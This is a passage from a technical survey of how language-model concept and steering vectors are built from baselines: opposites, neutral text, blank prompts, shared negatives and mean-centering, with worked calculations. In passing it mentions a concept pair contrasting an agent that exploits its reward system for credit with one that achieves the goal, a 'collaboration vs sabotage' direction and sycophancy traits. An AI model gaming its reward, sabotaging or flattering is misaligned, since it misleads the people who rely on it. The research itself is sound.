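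For each pair, the researchers wrote a one- or two-sentence description of the contrast, with some help from language models. One description contrasts an agent that works toward the intended goal with an agent that exploits the reward system to get credit without achieving it. A language model then invented a shared setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each pole. The researchers repeated this for five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models, producing 1,000 stories per pole and 2,072,000 in total. The dataset cost about $500, or 48 cents per pair.

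They extracted directions from six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They left out the first 50 tokens of each story before averaging, as in the emotion-story recipe.

#### Why the pair is the unit

Scherbakov and colleagues assign a direction to a pair of opposites rather than to a single concept, because the same concept gives different directions when paired with different opposites. In an appendix, they give two reasons for preferring a named opposite to the average over all other emotions, which Sofroniew and colleagues subtract.

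One reason to subtract a single opposite is the problem of unbalanced lists from the previous section. A calm direction built by subtracting mostly unpleasant emotions largely measures pleasantness, and its meaning shifts whenever the list changes. A direction built against a named opposite still depends on what is subtracted, but that is now a single choice, which readers can see in the name of the pair.

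The second is that stories about different emotions, written separately, also differ in topic, tone and plot. Matched stories share their setup and characters, so these differences cancel. This is a good reason to match stories, but it doesn't require an opposite, since a model could write a third, neutral story from the same setup.

#### How many stories a direction needs

With 8 stories per pole, the directions separated the two poles in new stories fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions built from separate sets of 8 stories had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per pole, the AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine to 0.91–0.93.

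A simple calculation reproduces the rise in cosine. Suppose that each estimated direction is the true direction plus random noise, and that the noise in two separate estimates is nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions usually are. With $N$ stories per pole, the cosine between two estimates is then about

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1 + k/N}$$

where $k$ measures how large the noise is compared with the true direction. The cosines at 8 stories imply a $k$ between 9 and 12.5. With that $k$, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which is what the researchers found.

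The formula also gives a rough idea of how much matching helps. At 500 stories per pole, it predicts a cosine of about 0.98, but the measured value was 0.994 to 0.995, which implies that the squared length of the noise was several times smaller than predicted. The tests with 8 to 128 stories sampled the two poles independently, so one pole could by chance contain more Russian diaries than the other. The test with 500 stories kept each story with its partner. Matching probably explains the extra precision, although the researchers did not isolate its effect.

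Detecting a concept takes fewer stories than estimating a stable direction, because noise in the direction shifts the scores of stories from both poles by about the same random amount. A direction that is half noise can therefore still sort stories well. The noise matters more if you want to compare the direction with others or interpret its components.

Pairs also differ in how many stories they need for their directions to converge. Egoism and altruism, truthfulness and lying, and loyalty and betrayal were among the slowest 5% to converge in every model. Stories about the two poles of such pairs tend to use similar words. A pilot with 8 stories per pole gives a good early indication of which pairs need more, because pairs with a higher AUROC at that size also tended to have more reproducible directions.

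#### Detecting the poles

The researchers tested whether the directions transfer by leaving out one language, genre or story-writing model during extraction and then classifying the omitted stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. The directions changed more than the scores did. A direction built without one writing model's stories had a median cosine similarity of about 0.87 with a direction built only from that model's stories.

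These scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used only word counts could also tell the matched English stories about opposites apart, with a median AUROC of 0.986. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. To check whether the directions merely track such words, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs with bland nouns such as "place". Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, but the cosine for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78.

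As a harder test on real text, the researchers scored 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages and kept the 128 texts that scored most strongly for each pole. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the parts of each text that drove its score expressed that pole. At least one text passed for every pair in every model family, and almost all pairs had 16 or more.

Overall, though, the judge accepted a passage in only 49 to 54% of the highest-scoring texts, so about half were false alarms by its standard. The judge was also told which pole to look for, which may have led it to accept more passages. The test doesn't measure how many examples of a concept the directions missed.

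#### Steering with the pairs

For steering, the researchers used 24 prompts per pair that fit the theme without favoring either pole. They added each direction at several layers and strengths, and gpt-oss-120b rated the responses from 0 to 2 on concept expression, relevance and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. At each model's best single setting, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma; ratings of 1, 1 and 2 would give a score of 1.2. The directions clearly had an effect, although stronger steering toward a pole also reduced fluency and relevance.

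In one published example, researchers used a love-minus-hate direction to steer Qwen3-8B as it answered whether homework helps children. The model called homework "a harmful practice" when pushed toward hate and "a valuable tool for academic growth" when pushed toward love. The second answer is favorable but contains no affection, like the mild approval that scored as high as love in the worked example.

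The researchers' 1,036 directions show a similar pattern as a group. The main axis along which they vary separated good from bad and accounted for 23 to 25% of their total squared length in each model family. The direction for earning trust as opposed to breaking it had a cosine of 0.90 with this axis, and the one for collaboration as opposed to sabotage had 0.87. The researchers said they worried that subtracting the average over all emotions lets general pleasantness into the direction. Subtracting a named opposite lets in something similar, because one pole of a typical pair is nicer than the other, and matching the setup can't cancel that difference.

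As an independent check, the researchers built a sentiment direction by subtracting the average over one-star product reviews from the average over five-star reviews. Its cosine similarity with the mean of all the concept directions, which closely follows the good-bad axis, was about 0.3. This overlap is moderate, but far larger than two random vectors of this size would have.

#### What the design cannot show

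Every direction in Feature Stories comes from two opposed sets of stories. Without a neutral set, there is no way to tell whether the opposite concept was a better baseline than neutral text. The held-out AUROC has the same limit, because it only measures how well a direction separates stories about a concept from stories about its opposite. A direction with a high score may still fail to separate honest stories from stories in which honesty never comes up.

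Without a neutral set, scores near zero are also hard to interpret. The researchers score each token by the cosine between its activation and the direction, and describe positive scores as pointing toward the concept and negative ones toward the antagonist. But the token's activation still contains the center. In the additive picture, $h \cdot v = c \cdot v + f \cdot v + e \cdot v$, and the first term is the same for every text. If that term is large and positive, a neutral text will seem to lean toward the concept. This did not affect the search for examples, because the researchers ranked texts separately for each direction, but they had to standardize the scores before comparing several directions. Neutral stories would provide a natural zero point.

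The design also doesn't test one concept against several different opposites. The closest evidence comes from similar pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference and 0.85 with care versus harm. The median cosine with other pairs was 0.16. This suggests that similar opposites can give nearly the same direction. But both concepts change from pair to pair, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of changing the opposite.

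### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. The model itself writes the texts by answering the same questions under two sets of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The vector is the difference of means between the two sets of answers. The answers are matched by question, although they can differ in length and content.

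"Discourages" can mean asking for a trait's opposite or only for its absence, and later studies have interpreted it in different ways. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) names an explicit opposite for each of seven traits.

| Trait | Opposite |
|---|---|
| evil | good |
| apathetic | empathetic |
| hallucinating (making things up) | factual |
| humorous | serious |
| impolite | polite |
| optimistic | pessimistic |
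| sycophantic | candid |

The list mixes several kinds of opposite. Optimistic and pessimistic are two ends of a scale, while making things up and being factual are closer to an either-or pair. The opposite of sycophantic could also be contrarian, but then needless disagreement would count as the lack of sycophancy. Apathetic minus empathetic is the reverse of empathetic minus apathetic, so the two traits share one line. Neutral baselines could give them two separate directions.

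Wu and Henriksson used these vectors to steer models that graded short answers to school test questions, written by language models simulating students. Steering toward evil or impolite generally made the grading harsher, and steering toward good or optimistic made it more lenient. Optimism has no obvious connection to grading, so one explanation is that the vectors share a component for general niceness, like the good-bad axis in Feature Stories. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and steering toward evil may make grading harsher without any shared component. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. The largest shift in the two Qwen models was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but steering gpt-oss-20b from evil toward good raised the average score it gave by 0.23.

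In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) also contrasted concepts with their opposites. For empathy, they used a positive instruction to show deep understanding and compassion, and a negative one to show detachment, "dismissing their emotional state as irrelevant". Text can lack empathy without dismissing anyone's feelings, so the resulting vector probably pushes away from coldness as well as toward warmth.

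Karny and colleagues had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and kept the negative answers that scored below 50. This filter applied a different standard from their instructions, because bland answers could pass as well as cold ones. The baseline could therefore be anything from a true opposite to neutral text, depending on how closely the model followed the negative instruction, which may vary by trait.

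In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) cover 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They describe their negative set only as answers that do not express the trait. The content of those answers depends on how the model normally behaves, though the description makes the baseline sound neutral.

They found that both models already expressed some traits strongly without steering, such as empathy when the model played a clinician. For such a trait, an ordinary answer can't serve as the negative example because it already shows the trait. The researcher has to instruct the model to leave the trait out, and an answer that deliberately withholds empathy from a distressed person may read as cold. For a trait the model seldom shows, such as exaggeration, an ordinary answer would work as a neutral baseline.

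The positive set can fail as well. When the instructions contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the answers, so Zeng and colleagues had no positive texts to subtract the baseline from. They got a vector by running the procedure on a version of the model that someone else had retrained to be less restrained. Adding that vector to the original model made its answers more evil, although it still sometimes refused. An antonym baseline therefore requires either a model that will write texts for both the concept and its opposite, or texts written by someone else.

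## Subtracting a neutral or empty text

A neutral baseline works even for concepts without an opposite, such as nurses or the fantasy genre, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual training pair as one text that shows a behavior and one that shows its "opposite or absence". The paper's sample pair is "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining". The second sentence literally means only that the speaker is not happy, but most readers would take the speaker to be unhappy.

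### Four texts that pass for neutral

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' collection, Concept Variants, separates two meanings of neutral. For each of 24 topics, such as a film, it contains a positive sentence ("I found the film wonderfully engaging"), a negative one and two neutral ones. One neutral sentence is a plain description ("I watched the film in the evening"), and the other states indifference ("I had no strong feelings about the film"). Other researchers use a blank prompt or unrelated text as a baseline.

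The table lists what each subtraction should leave in the direction besides praise, if we treat the positive sentence as a sum of parts.

| Subtracted text | What cancels | What remains besides praise |
|---|---|---|
| a blank prompt | the center, at best | the film, the grammar and length of a sentence, strong feeling |
| "The train leaves at nine" | the center and most of the sentence form | the film, strong feeling |
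| "I watched the film in the evening" | the center, the sentence form and the film | strong feeling, the fact that the speaker gives an opinion |
| "I had no strong feelings about the film" | the center, the sentence form, the film and the report of a reaction | strong feeling, the reverse of the phrase "no strong feelings" |

When the baseline is unrelated text, the direction keeps a topic only to the extent that the concept texts share it. If texts of praise cover films, hotels, soups and bicycles, the remaining topic is something like "things that people review". If the concept is itself a topic, such as glaciers, the direction should include that topic, so unrelated text is a sensible baseline.

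Subtracting same-topic text removes the film's topic from the direction but not the things that come with praise, such as emotional intensity, as the worked example showed. The statement of indifference also isn't quite neutral. Someone who writes "I had no strong feelings about the film" is hardly recommending it, so this baseline may lean slightly toward criticism.

### Blank prompts

Blank text is the easiest baseline to make, and Turner and colleagues used it in several of their 2023 experiments on GPT-2 XL. To build a conspiracy vector, they took the activations for "Bush did 9/11 because" just before layer 23 and subtracted those for a single space. They then added this vector, with a coefficient of 1, while the model continued the prompt "Barack Obama was born in". The unsteered model gave Hawaii as the birthplace, while the steered model wrote that he was born "in a secret CIA prison"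 and was responsible for the survival of ISIS and for Hillary Clinton's election defeat.

The phrase in this example contains more than a conspiracy theory. It also names an American president and a terrorist attack, and it breaks off at "because". Subtracting a blank removes none of this. The steered text contains terrorism and American politics, but we can't tell from one example whether these came from the conspiracy part of the vector, from the other topics left in it or from the prompt, which already named a president. Subtracting "Bush signed the bill because" would have removed the president and the unfinished clause.

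Subtracting a blank also helped with the love vector described earlier. A blank is a better match for a single word than for a sentence. The wedding vector was the word "wedding" minus a space, so no sentence grammar or length remained in it.

What a blank fails to cancel can make unrelated directions look alike. Suppose that two concepts have parts $f_1$ and $f_2$ of equal length, at right angles to each other, and that the baseline leaves the same remainder $r$ in both directions, at right angles to $f_1$ and $f_2$. The directions are then $f_1 + r$ and $f_2 + r$, and their cosine is

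$$\cos = \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|f\|^2 + \|r\|^2}$$

where $\|f\|$ is the length the two concept parts share. If the remainder is as long as the concept part, the cosine is 0.5, and if it is twice as long, the cosine is 0.8. Directions for praise and for glaciers could then seem closely related merely because both came from full sentences.

In many models, an empty prompt, without even a space, leaves only the beginning-of-sequence token, so the whole baseline is the activation of one unusual token. That activation may not resemble the average for ordinary text, so it is worth at least comparing it with an average over some ordinary sentences.

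### Describing the topic or stating indifference

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared their two kinds of neutral sentence by testing how well each direction carries over to new topics. They subtracted a reference average from the positive average on some of the topics to get a direction. They then did the same on each left-out topic and measured what share of the new vector's squared length lay along the first direction. This share is the squared cosine, so 100% means the two directions match exactly. The table gives the averages for sentiment, in percent.

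| Subtracted from positive | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative sentences | 41 | 35 | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| plain descriptions | 37 | 42 | 66 | 53 | 11 |
| statements of indifference | 76 | 80 | 93 | 88 | 17 |

Subtracting indifference gave a more consistent direction than the other neutral baseline in all five models, and the 95% intervals for the two never overlap. However, each row has its own target, because the left-out topics use the same kind of reference sentence as the topics that produced the direction. A high score therefore shows that the subtraction does the same thing on every topic, but not necessarily that it isolates praise.

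A repeated phrase would produce the same result. If most of the indifferent sentences say "I had no strong feelings about" something, then subtracting them also subtracts that phrase's contribution from every topic's difference, which makes the differences more alike. Plain descriptions have to vary more because different topics need different verbs, such as "watch" for films and "eat" for soup.

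The sentences about depression show the same pattern. The collection's symptom sentence about hobbies is "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal". One reference is a denial in nearly the same words ("have not lost their ordinary appeal"), and another describes ordinary life ("interest me about as much as before"). Depending on the model, the shares were 29 to 89% with the denial and 16 to 46% with the description. Much of the consistent part with the denial may simply be the word "not".

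In the political sentences, the two kinds of neutral sentence gave almost the same shares, 57 to 65% for descriptions and 57 to 64% for undecided speakers. Subtracting the right-leaning sentences gave only 2 to 33%. In the printed example on health insurance, the left-leaning and right-leaning speakers both begin their position with "I favor", while neither neutral sentence contains those words. If the other topics follow the same pattern, then left minus neutral mostly captures favoring something, which right-leaning speakers do just as much. This would help explain why a step along that direction in Qwen moved the political score slightly the wrong way.

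The researchers also checked whether their neutral sentences vary from positive to negative. They found the 20 main directions along which these sentences differ and measured how much of the positive-minus-negative difference on a left-out topic fell within them. For sentiment, 6 to 23% did, compared with 12 to 38% when the directions came from the same number of opinionated sentences. So the neutral sentences vary less in opinion, as they should. But the test measures only how widely the sentences spread, so a set that all leaned equally toward praise would also pass. The comparison also matched topics but not wording.

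Averaging neutral texts of both kinds, written in varied words, can limit these problems. The phrase "no strong feelings" then has less weight, and the baseline includes some speakers who report a reaction. The strong feeling remains in the direction because none of the neutral texts contains it.

### Telling a model to avoid the concept and its opposite

Few people write thousands of neutral texts by hand. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They trained linear classifiers on the activations instead of subtracting averages, but the same texts could be used to compute a difference of means. Their procedure has five steps.

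1. Write a definition of the concept. Theirs for envy is resentment or discontent at an advantage that someone else seems to have.
2. Take one to three consecutive sentences from an old book as a template. They prepared 30,000 templates, which work for any concept.
3. Have the model write one text with the concept and one without it, both following the template's order of subjects and verbs.
4. Label every text again with a separate prompt, and keep a pair only if one text has the concept and the other lacks it.
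5. Delete pairs that name the concept or a close synonym, such as "jealous" for envy.

The instructions for the texts without the concept require a context that is irrelevant to the concept, and define irrelevant as "not even showing the opposite". A text about a lazy employee therefore should not be used as the neutral text for ambition. This is the clearest published wording for a neutral baseline among the recipes covered here, and it is easy to reuse.

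The later steps don't enforce it, though. The labeling prompt covers only whether a text implies the concept, so a text that shows the opposite counts as lacking the concept. Some printed examples suggest this happens. In one envy pair, the speaker in the text without envy admires someone's profile picture and leaves "a heartfelt comment". In another, the speaker hopes Jack will "excel in his running". Pleasure in someone else's success is close to the opposite of envy. A labeling prompt with three answers (present, absent, opposite) would catch such cases.

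Following a template also doesn't keep the topic fixed. One template describes a woman who spends a day and a night baking bread with help from her daughter. In the ambitious version, a woman develops "innovative apps" with support from the startup community, and in the other, she sorts family albums with her niece and cousin. The versions differ in ambition, but also in topic, since one is about work and the other about family. If many pairs are like this, an ambition direction will also represent work and technology. To cancel these topics, the second text would have to show someone making apps without any particular drive.

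Judging whether a concept is absent from a text is also hard. Four people labeled 397 texts for ambition, and Abdelwahab and colleagues kept the 360 on which the labelers agreed closely enough. The labeling prompt matched the human labels on 98% of these texts, but on only 92 or 93% for the other three concepts. At 92 or 93%, roughly one text in thirteen is mislabeled. A few envious texts in the neutral set make the envy direction shorter but don't change its orientation much.

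### Shared negatives and matched negatives

Writing separate neutral texts for every concept takes a lot of work. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect concepts and steer models, avoids this by using one set of negatives for all its concepts. A language model writes each positive example by responding to an instruction in a way that incorporates the concept. The negatives are ordinary responses to other, independently sampled instructions.

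Because every concept shares the same baseline $b$, the direction for concept $i$ is $v_i = \mu_i - b$, and the difference between two directions is

$$v_i - v_j = \mu_i - \mu_j$$

The baseline $b$ cancels in the difference between two directions. A poor choice of $b$ shifts every direction by the same vector, so it changes the cosines between directions but doesn't affect comparisons that rely on their differences. In practice, a shared set of this kind is close to a mean-centered baseline.

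The shared set does let one unintended difference, genre, into the direction. *AxBench* assigns each concept a genre but draws the instructions for the negatives from every genre. If the positives for a programming concept are mostly answers to programming questions, subtracting answers of all kinds leaves programming in general in the direction. The benchmark also has "hard negatives", texts about related concepts that should not trigger the detector, but it uses them only for evaluation. For a love direction, a hard negative might be a text about loyalty between old colleagues, and a direction built without such texts is not fitted to distinguish love from loyalty.

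*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), a suite for testing steering methods, reuses the AxBench prompts but generates both responses in a pair from the same instruction. If the instruction asks for a soup recipe and the concept is glaciers, one response is a soup recipe that mentions glaciers and the other is an ordinary soup recipe. Subtracting the second from the first removes the soup content, which a shared set of negatives would not do reliably.

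The remaining problem is that the prompt for the positive response asks the model to bring in the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", while the prompt for the negative response asks for a natural answer. If the concept is glaciers and the instruction is to write a soup recipe, the difference between the responses may reflect oddness as well as glaciers. Steering with it could make the model's writing stranger for reasons unrelated to the concept or the steering strength. The remedy is to choose instructions that suit the concept, such as a question about holidays in Norway for glaciers.

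Researchers can also leave the negative texts as they are and choose among their activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, pair each token's activation in the positive texts with the activation in the negative texts that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then subtract within each pair. They reason that an activation holds information about both the token and its context, so if the tokens are alike, the subtraction should leave the difference in context. A negative activation can be paired with several positives, so they search in batches to keep a few negatives from appearing in most of the pairs.

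Hiramatsu and colleagues use the pairs to train a small network that splits the differences into recurring components. The effect of matching on a plain average is easy to work out. If $w_j$ is the share of positive activations whose nearest match is the negative activation $a_j$, the average of the matched differences is

$$\mu_+ - \sum_j w_j\, a_j$$

This is an ordinary difference of means, except that negatives resembling the positives get more weight in the baseline and the rest get little or none.

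For example, suppose the positives are love letters at (3, 5, 0), where the three axes are love, letter format and recipe format. The negatives are nine recipes at (0, 0, 5) and one ordinary letter at (0, 5, 0). The plain average of the negatives is (0, 0.5, 4.5), which gives a "love" direction of (3, 4.5, -4.5) that is mostly format. Matching each love letter with the ordinary letter instead gives (3, 0, 0).

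Matching can also remove some of the concept. If the negatives include a fond letter at (1, 5, 0), it is matched to the love letter instead of the ordinary letter because it is more similar, and the difference shrinks to (2, 0, 0). The direction stays the same in this example, but with real activations the concept part of the difference shrinks while the noise does not, so the direction becomes less accurate. Matching therefore works best when the negative texts don't contain the concept, which is also when it is safe to match on topic and format by hand.

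Hiramatsu and colleagues use two baselines in one paper. For a biomedical direction, they subtract Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and argue that this cancels generic assistant behavior. For an "unsafe" direction, they subtract safe answers from the most unsafe ones, which is closer to an opposite baseline. They found components related to rejection in the unsafe direction. One likely reason is that many safe answers to dangerous questions are refusals, so refusal separates the two sets almost as well as safety does.

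### Whether a default answer is neutral

Several of these methods treat a chat model's ordinary answer as the absence of the concept. This is reasonable for glaciers, because a model asked for a soup recipe won't mention them. It often fails for manner and attitude, because developers train chat models to be polite and helpful, and to hedge, so the ordinary answer already has some of these traits. For example, Zeng and colleagues found empathy in unsteered models playing a clinician.

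Suppose answers written under an instruction to be polite have a politeness of 10, default answers have 8, and answers written under an instruction to be impolite have 0. Suppose the polite answers are also longer than both other sets, by 2 on some scale of length. Subtracting the impolite answers from the polite ones then leaves 10 of politeness and 2 of length, while subtracting the default answers leaves 2 of each, so half of the "politeness" direction is length. The closer the default answers are to the concept, the larger the share of the direction that comes from unintended differences. Subtracting default answers may also give a direction from courteous to gushing instead of from rude to courteous.

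*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies the default persona of chat models but doesn't use default answers as negatives for its trait directions. It applies the persona-vector method to 240 traits and keeps only those with enough prompt pairs whose answers differ by at least 50 points on a 0-to-100 rating of the trait. A default-answer baseline would fail this test for any trait on which the model's default answers already score above 50. Applying the same rule to a neutral baseline would be an easy safeguard.

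For harmful traits, the default can distort the result in the other direction. If a model usually refuses cruel requests, cruel minus default contains the reverse of refusing, so the "neutral" baseline acts somewhat like an opposite. On political questions, the result depends on where the default answer falls between left and right. If it leans left, left minus default is short and noisy, while right minus default is long and looks strong and clean. Someone comparing the two vectors could conclude that the model represents right-wing views more clearly, when the difference comes from the baseline.

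The default answer has one real advantage, which concerns steering. Let $\mu_d$ be the average activation on default answers. Then

$$\mu_d + 1 \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_d) = \mu_+$$

so adding the direction with a coefficient of 1 moves the average default activation exactly to the average activation for the concept. A steered model starts from its default behavior, so this baseline measures the distance it has to travel. An antonym baseline measures the distance from the far pole, which overshoots for any model that starts in between. The advantage applies only if the steered prompts resemble those that produced the averages.

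The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* requires each set of test prompts to let a behavior appear without naming it, because many behaviors don't appear on neutral text. The requirement is for measuring side effects, but it suits baselines too. A question about the weather gives a model no reason to refuse, so answers to it differ from refusals in subject and tone as well as in whether the model refuses. A better neutral text for refusal is an answer to a request that the model might have refused but didn't, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

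## Subtracting an average of many texts

A mean-centered baseline is the model's average activation over a large collection of texts, which the researcher subtracts from the average activation for the concept. This method needs neither an opposite nor a definition of neutral. The hard part is choosing the collection, because web pages, stories in general and stories about emotions have different averages.

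### How researchers found the center

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath got better results from word embeddings by subtracting the average vector from every word's vector, then removing the few directions along which the remaining vectors varied most. Jorgensen and colleagues say this directly inspired mean-centering. They also cite Ethayarajh (2019) and Cai and colleagues (2021), who found that activations inside language models aren't centered on zero either.

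To detect a center, researchers take many pairs of activations and average their cosines. Without a center, the average should be near 0. Suppose instead that every activation is the center $c$ plus a part of length $r$ that points its own way. The average cosine is then about

$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + r^2}$$

An average of 0.5 means the center is as long as the rest of the activation, and 0.8 means it is twice as long.

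Jorgensen and colleagues measured this in eight models. The four GPT-2 models had a center at every layer of the residual stream. In the two largest, it grew over the first few layers, so the layers themselves add most of it. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models from 2021 and 2022, also had a strong center. The center was much weaker in the two Llama-2 models, though not zero.

The size of the center therefore depends on the model, and results from GPT-2 may overstate how much subtracting it helps in other models. The Llama-2 result also suggests that ojorgensen's guess about why the center exists is incomplete, because Llama-2 rescales its activations too but has a much smaller center.

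The center also differs between parts of a layer. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a second step, which processes each token separately. The attention outputs had a smaller center than the residual stream, and the second step's outputs had one mainly near the end of the model. A direction built from one of these outputs therefore needs a baseline averaged from the same output.

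### The mean-centering recipe

The recipe that Jorgensen and colleagues published in December 2023 has four steps.

1. Run the model on texts that show the concept, and average the activations at one layer over all tokens.
2. Do the same for a sample of the model's training data.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. To steer, add a multiple of the result to the activation of the prompt's last token.

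Their sample for GPT-2 was 200 short texts from an open reconstruction of its training data. Even a sample this small estimates the overall mean fairly well. If texts typically lie a distance $s$ from that mean, the average of $n$ independent texts misses it by about $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is 7% of $s$ for 200 texts. The concept average has the same kind of error, often larger because it usually comes from fewer texts. Beyond a few hundred texts, the choice of baseline texts matters more than their number.

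Averaging over tokens rather than texts gives long documents more weight, so a few very long legal contracts would pull the average toward contracts. Averaging within each text first, as the emotion-story recipe does, avoids this.

### The 2023 experiments

#### Word lists

The identical word lists described earlier for fantasy, science fiction and sports came from 200 short stories per genre that Jorgensen and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5. After centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science fiction list included "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

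Some of the raw averages already showed faint signs of the genre. In one of the appendix's longer lists, "enchanted" ranked sixth for fantasy, below words such as "massive" and "enormous". Subtracting the center removed the words above it.

The layer labels on these lists are unreliable. The appendix labels one set of centered lists as layer 1, but the earlier blog post gives the same words for layer 29, so at least one label must be wrong. The lists are good evidence that centering uncovers the genre, but they don't show at which layers.

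#### Toxic comments

In the next experiment, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of toxic internet comments, and two classifiers scored its continuations for toxicity and positive sentiment. The researchers tuned each steering method to minimize toxicity. A mean-centered "loving" direction did best on both scores, ahead of a love-minus-hate vector.

This comparison doesn't show that the corpus average is a better baseline than the opposite. The loving direction came from 500 paragraphs, while love minus hate came from the words "Love" and "Hate" alone, following the single-pair method of Turner and colleagues. The two vectors differ in baseline and in the number and length of their texts, and any of these differences could explain the result. A fair test would have subtracted the average for 500 hateful paragraphs from the average for the 500 loving ones.

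The centered loving direction did better than the uncentered one, and the comparison is fair because both used the same 500 paragraphs. This supports subtracting the center, which an antonym baseline also does.

The researchers asked for four lines of loving text, and the samples they print are rhymed verses addressed to a lover. Ordinary web pages are rarely in verse, so subtracting their average leaves verse, rhyme and the word "you" in the direction. Some of the drop in toxicity could come from pushing the model toward poetry. Subtracting an average of four-line poems on other subjects would have removed the poetic form from the direction.

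The researchers also built a direction from internet comments that raters had scored zero for toxicity, insults, threats and similar faults. It reduced toxicity without raising sentiment much. Using different concept texts with the same baseline changed the tone of the result.

#### Story genres

Jorgensen and colleagues saw the main advantage of their method in cases like story genres, which have no obvious opposite. They gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story in one genre and steered it toward another. To measure the effect, they counted word stems that appeared in only one genre's stories. Steering made the target genre's words more frequent and the original genre's words less frequent. In an example with Llama-2 7B, a boy playing football came inside to report a strange creature in the garden, which turned out to be "a magical fairy".

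The experiment compared these results only with unsteered text, so it shows that a mean-centered genre direction works, but not whether subtracting other stories would have worked better.

#### Function vectors

The last experiment used function vectors, a method from Todd and colleagues (2023) for making a model perform a task. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals. Adding that average when the model reads "England:" should make it answer "London", even without examples in the prompt.

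Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted an average over training text from these vectors in GPT-J and tested the results on six tasks. At layer 15, average accuracy rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. The other four, including finding antonyms and forming plurals, improved only slightly.

Centering helped at most layers but not all. The researchers expected it to help most at layers where the center was largest, but differences in the center between layers didn't predict the gains. The experiment shows that centering can help a lot but doesn't establish when it will.

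Subtracting an average of general text also leaves information about the prompt format in a function vector, because the worked examples all have a word followed by a colon and an answer, and most web pages don't. Subtracting an average over the prompts for all six tasks would remove that format and keep what distinguishes one task from another. But the format may help the model answer with a single word, so removing it could also lower accuracy.

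### Which texts to average

The sports stories show how the choice of texts to average changes a direction. When ojorgensen subtracted an average over general text, the words closest to the sports direction included "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", which fit dramatic fiction as much as sport. Subtracting an average over stories of different genres instead gave "applause", "clinch", "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley", which are much more closely related to sport.

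This is one example from one layer, and the post doesn't list the genres in the mixture. If there are only a few, the choice of genres affects the direction. The baseline is also unclear in another example, which the post introduces as science fiction minus stories, while the settings printed below it are for science fiction minus sports.

The better baseline depends on the texts the direction will be used on. Someone looking for sports stories in a collection of novels should subtract an average over novels, because the story format won't help tell them apart. Someone looking for sports stories in a mixture of web pages can leave the story format in the direction, since it is part of what they want to find. If they also want sports news, keeping the format would make the direction favor fiction over match reports.

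The baseline texts should also be processed the same way as the concept texts. If the concept average skips the first 50 tokens of each story, the baseline should skip the first 50 tokens of each text too, since early tokens can have unusual activations. If the concept texts are answers in a chat, subtracting an average over plain web pages leaves the effect of the chat format in every concept direction.

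The same question arises when the baseline is a set of words rather than longer texts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether a model can notice and name a concept that the researcher has added to its activations. A follow-up study, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), builds its concept vectors from concrete nouns such as "Dust", "Satellites" and "Trumpets", paired with a large set of baseline words.

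In this kind of test, if the baseline left a shared part in every concept vector, such as "the user is asking about a word", the model might detect that part in every trial. It would then seem to detect the added concept while having little information about which concept it was. Subtracting the average over many other words in the same prompt removes the shared part.

The choice of words to average over still matters. Subtracting the average vector for other concrete nouns from the vector for "Trumpets" also removes what physical objects have in common. Subtracting an average over words of all kinds, including "justice" and "quickly", leaves that in, so the vectors for trumpets and dust would be more similar.

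### Emotion vectors

The best-known use of a sibling average is the emotion-vector method that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. Anthropic did not release its stories or code, but Adam Hollowell rebuilt the method in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, using Google's Gemma 2 27B instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

#### Shared topics

The recipe begins with 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence or a student who loses a scholarship. For each topic and each of 171 emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories about a character who feels that emotion, without naming it. This gives 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Hollowell read 300 of his regenerated stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

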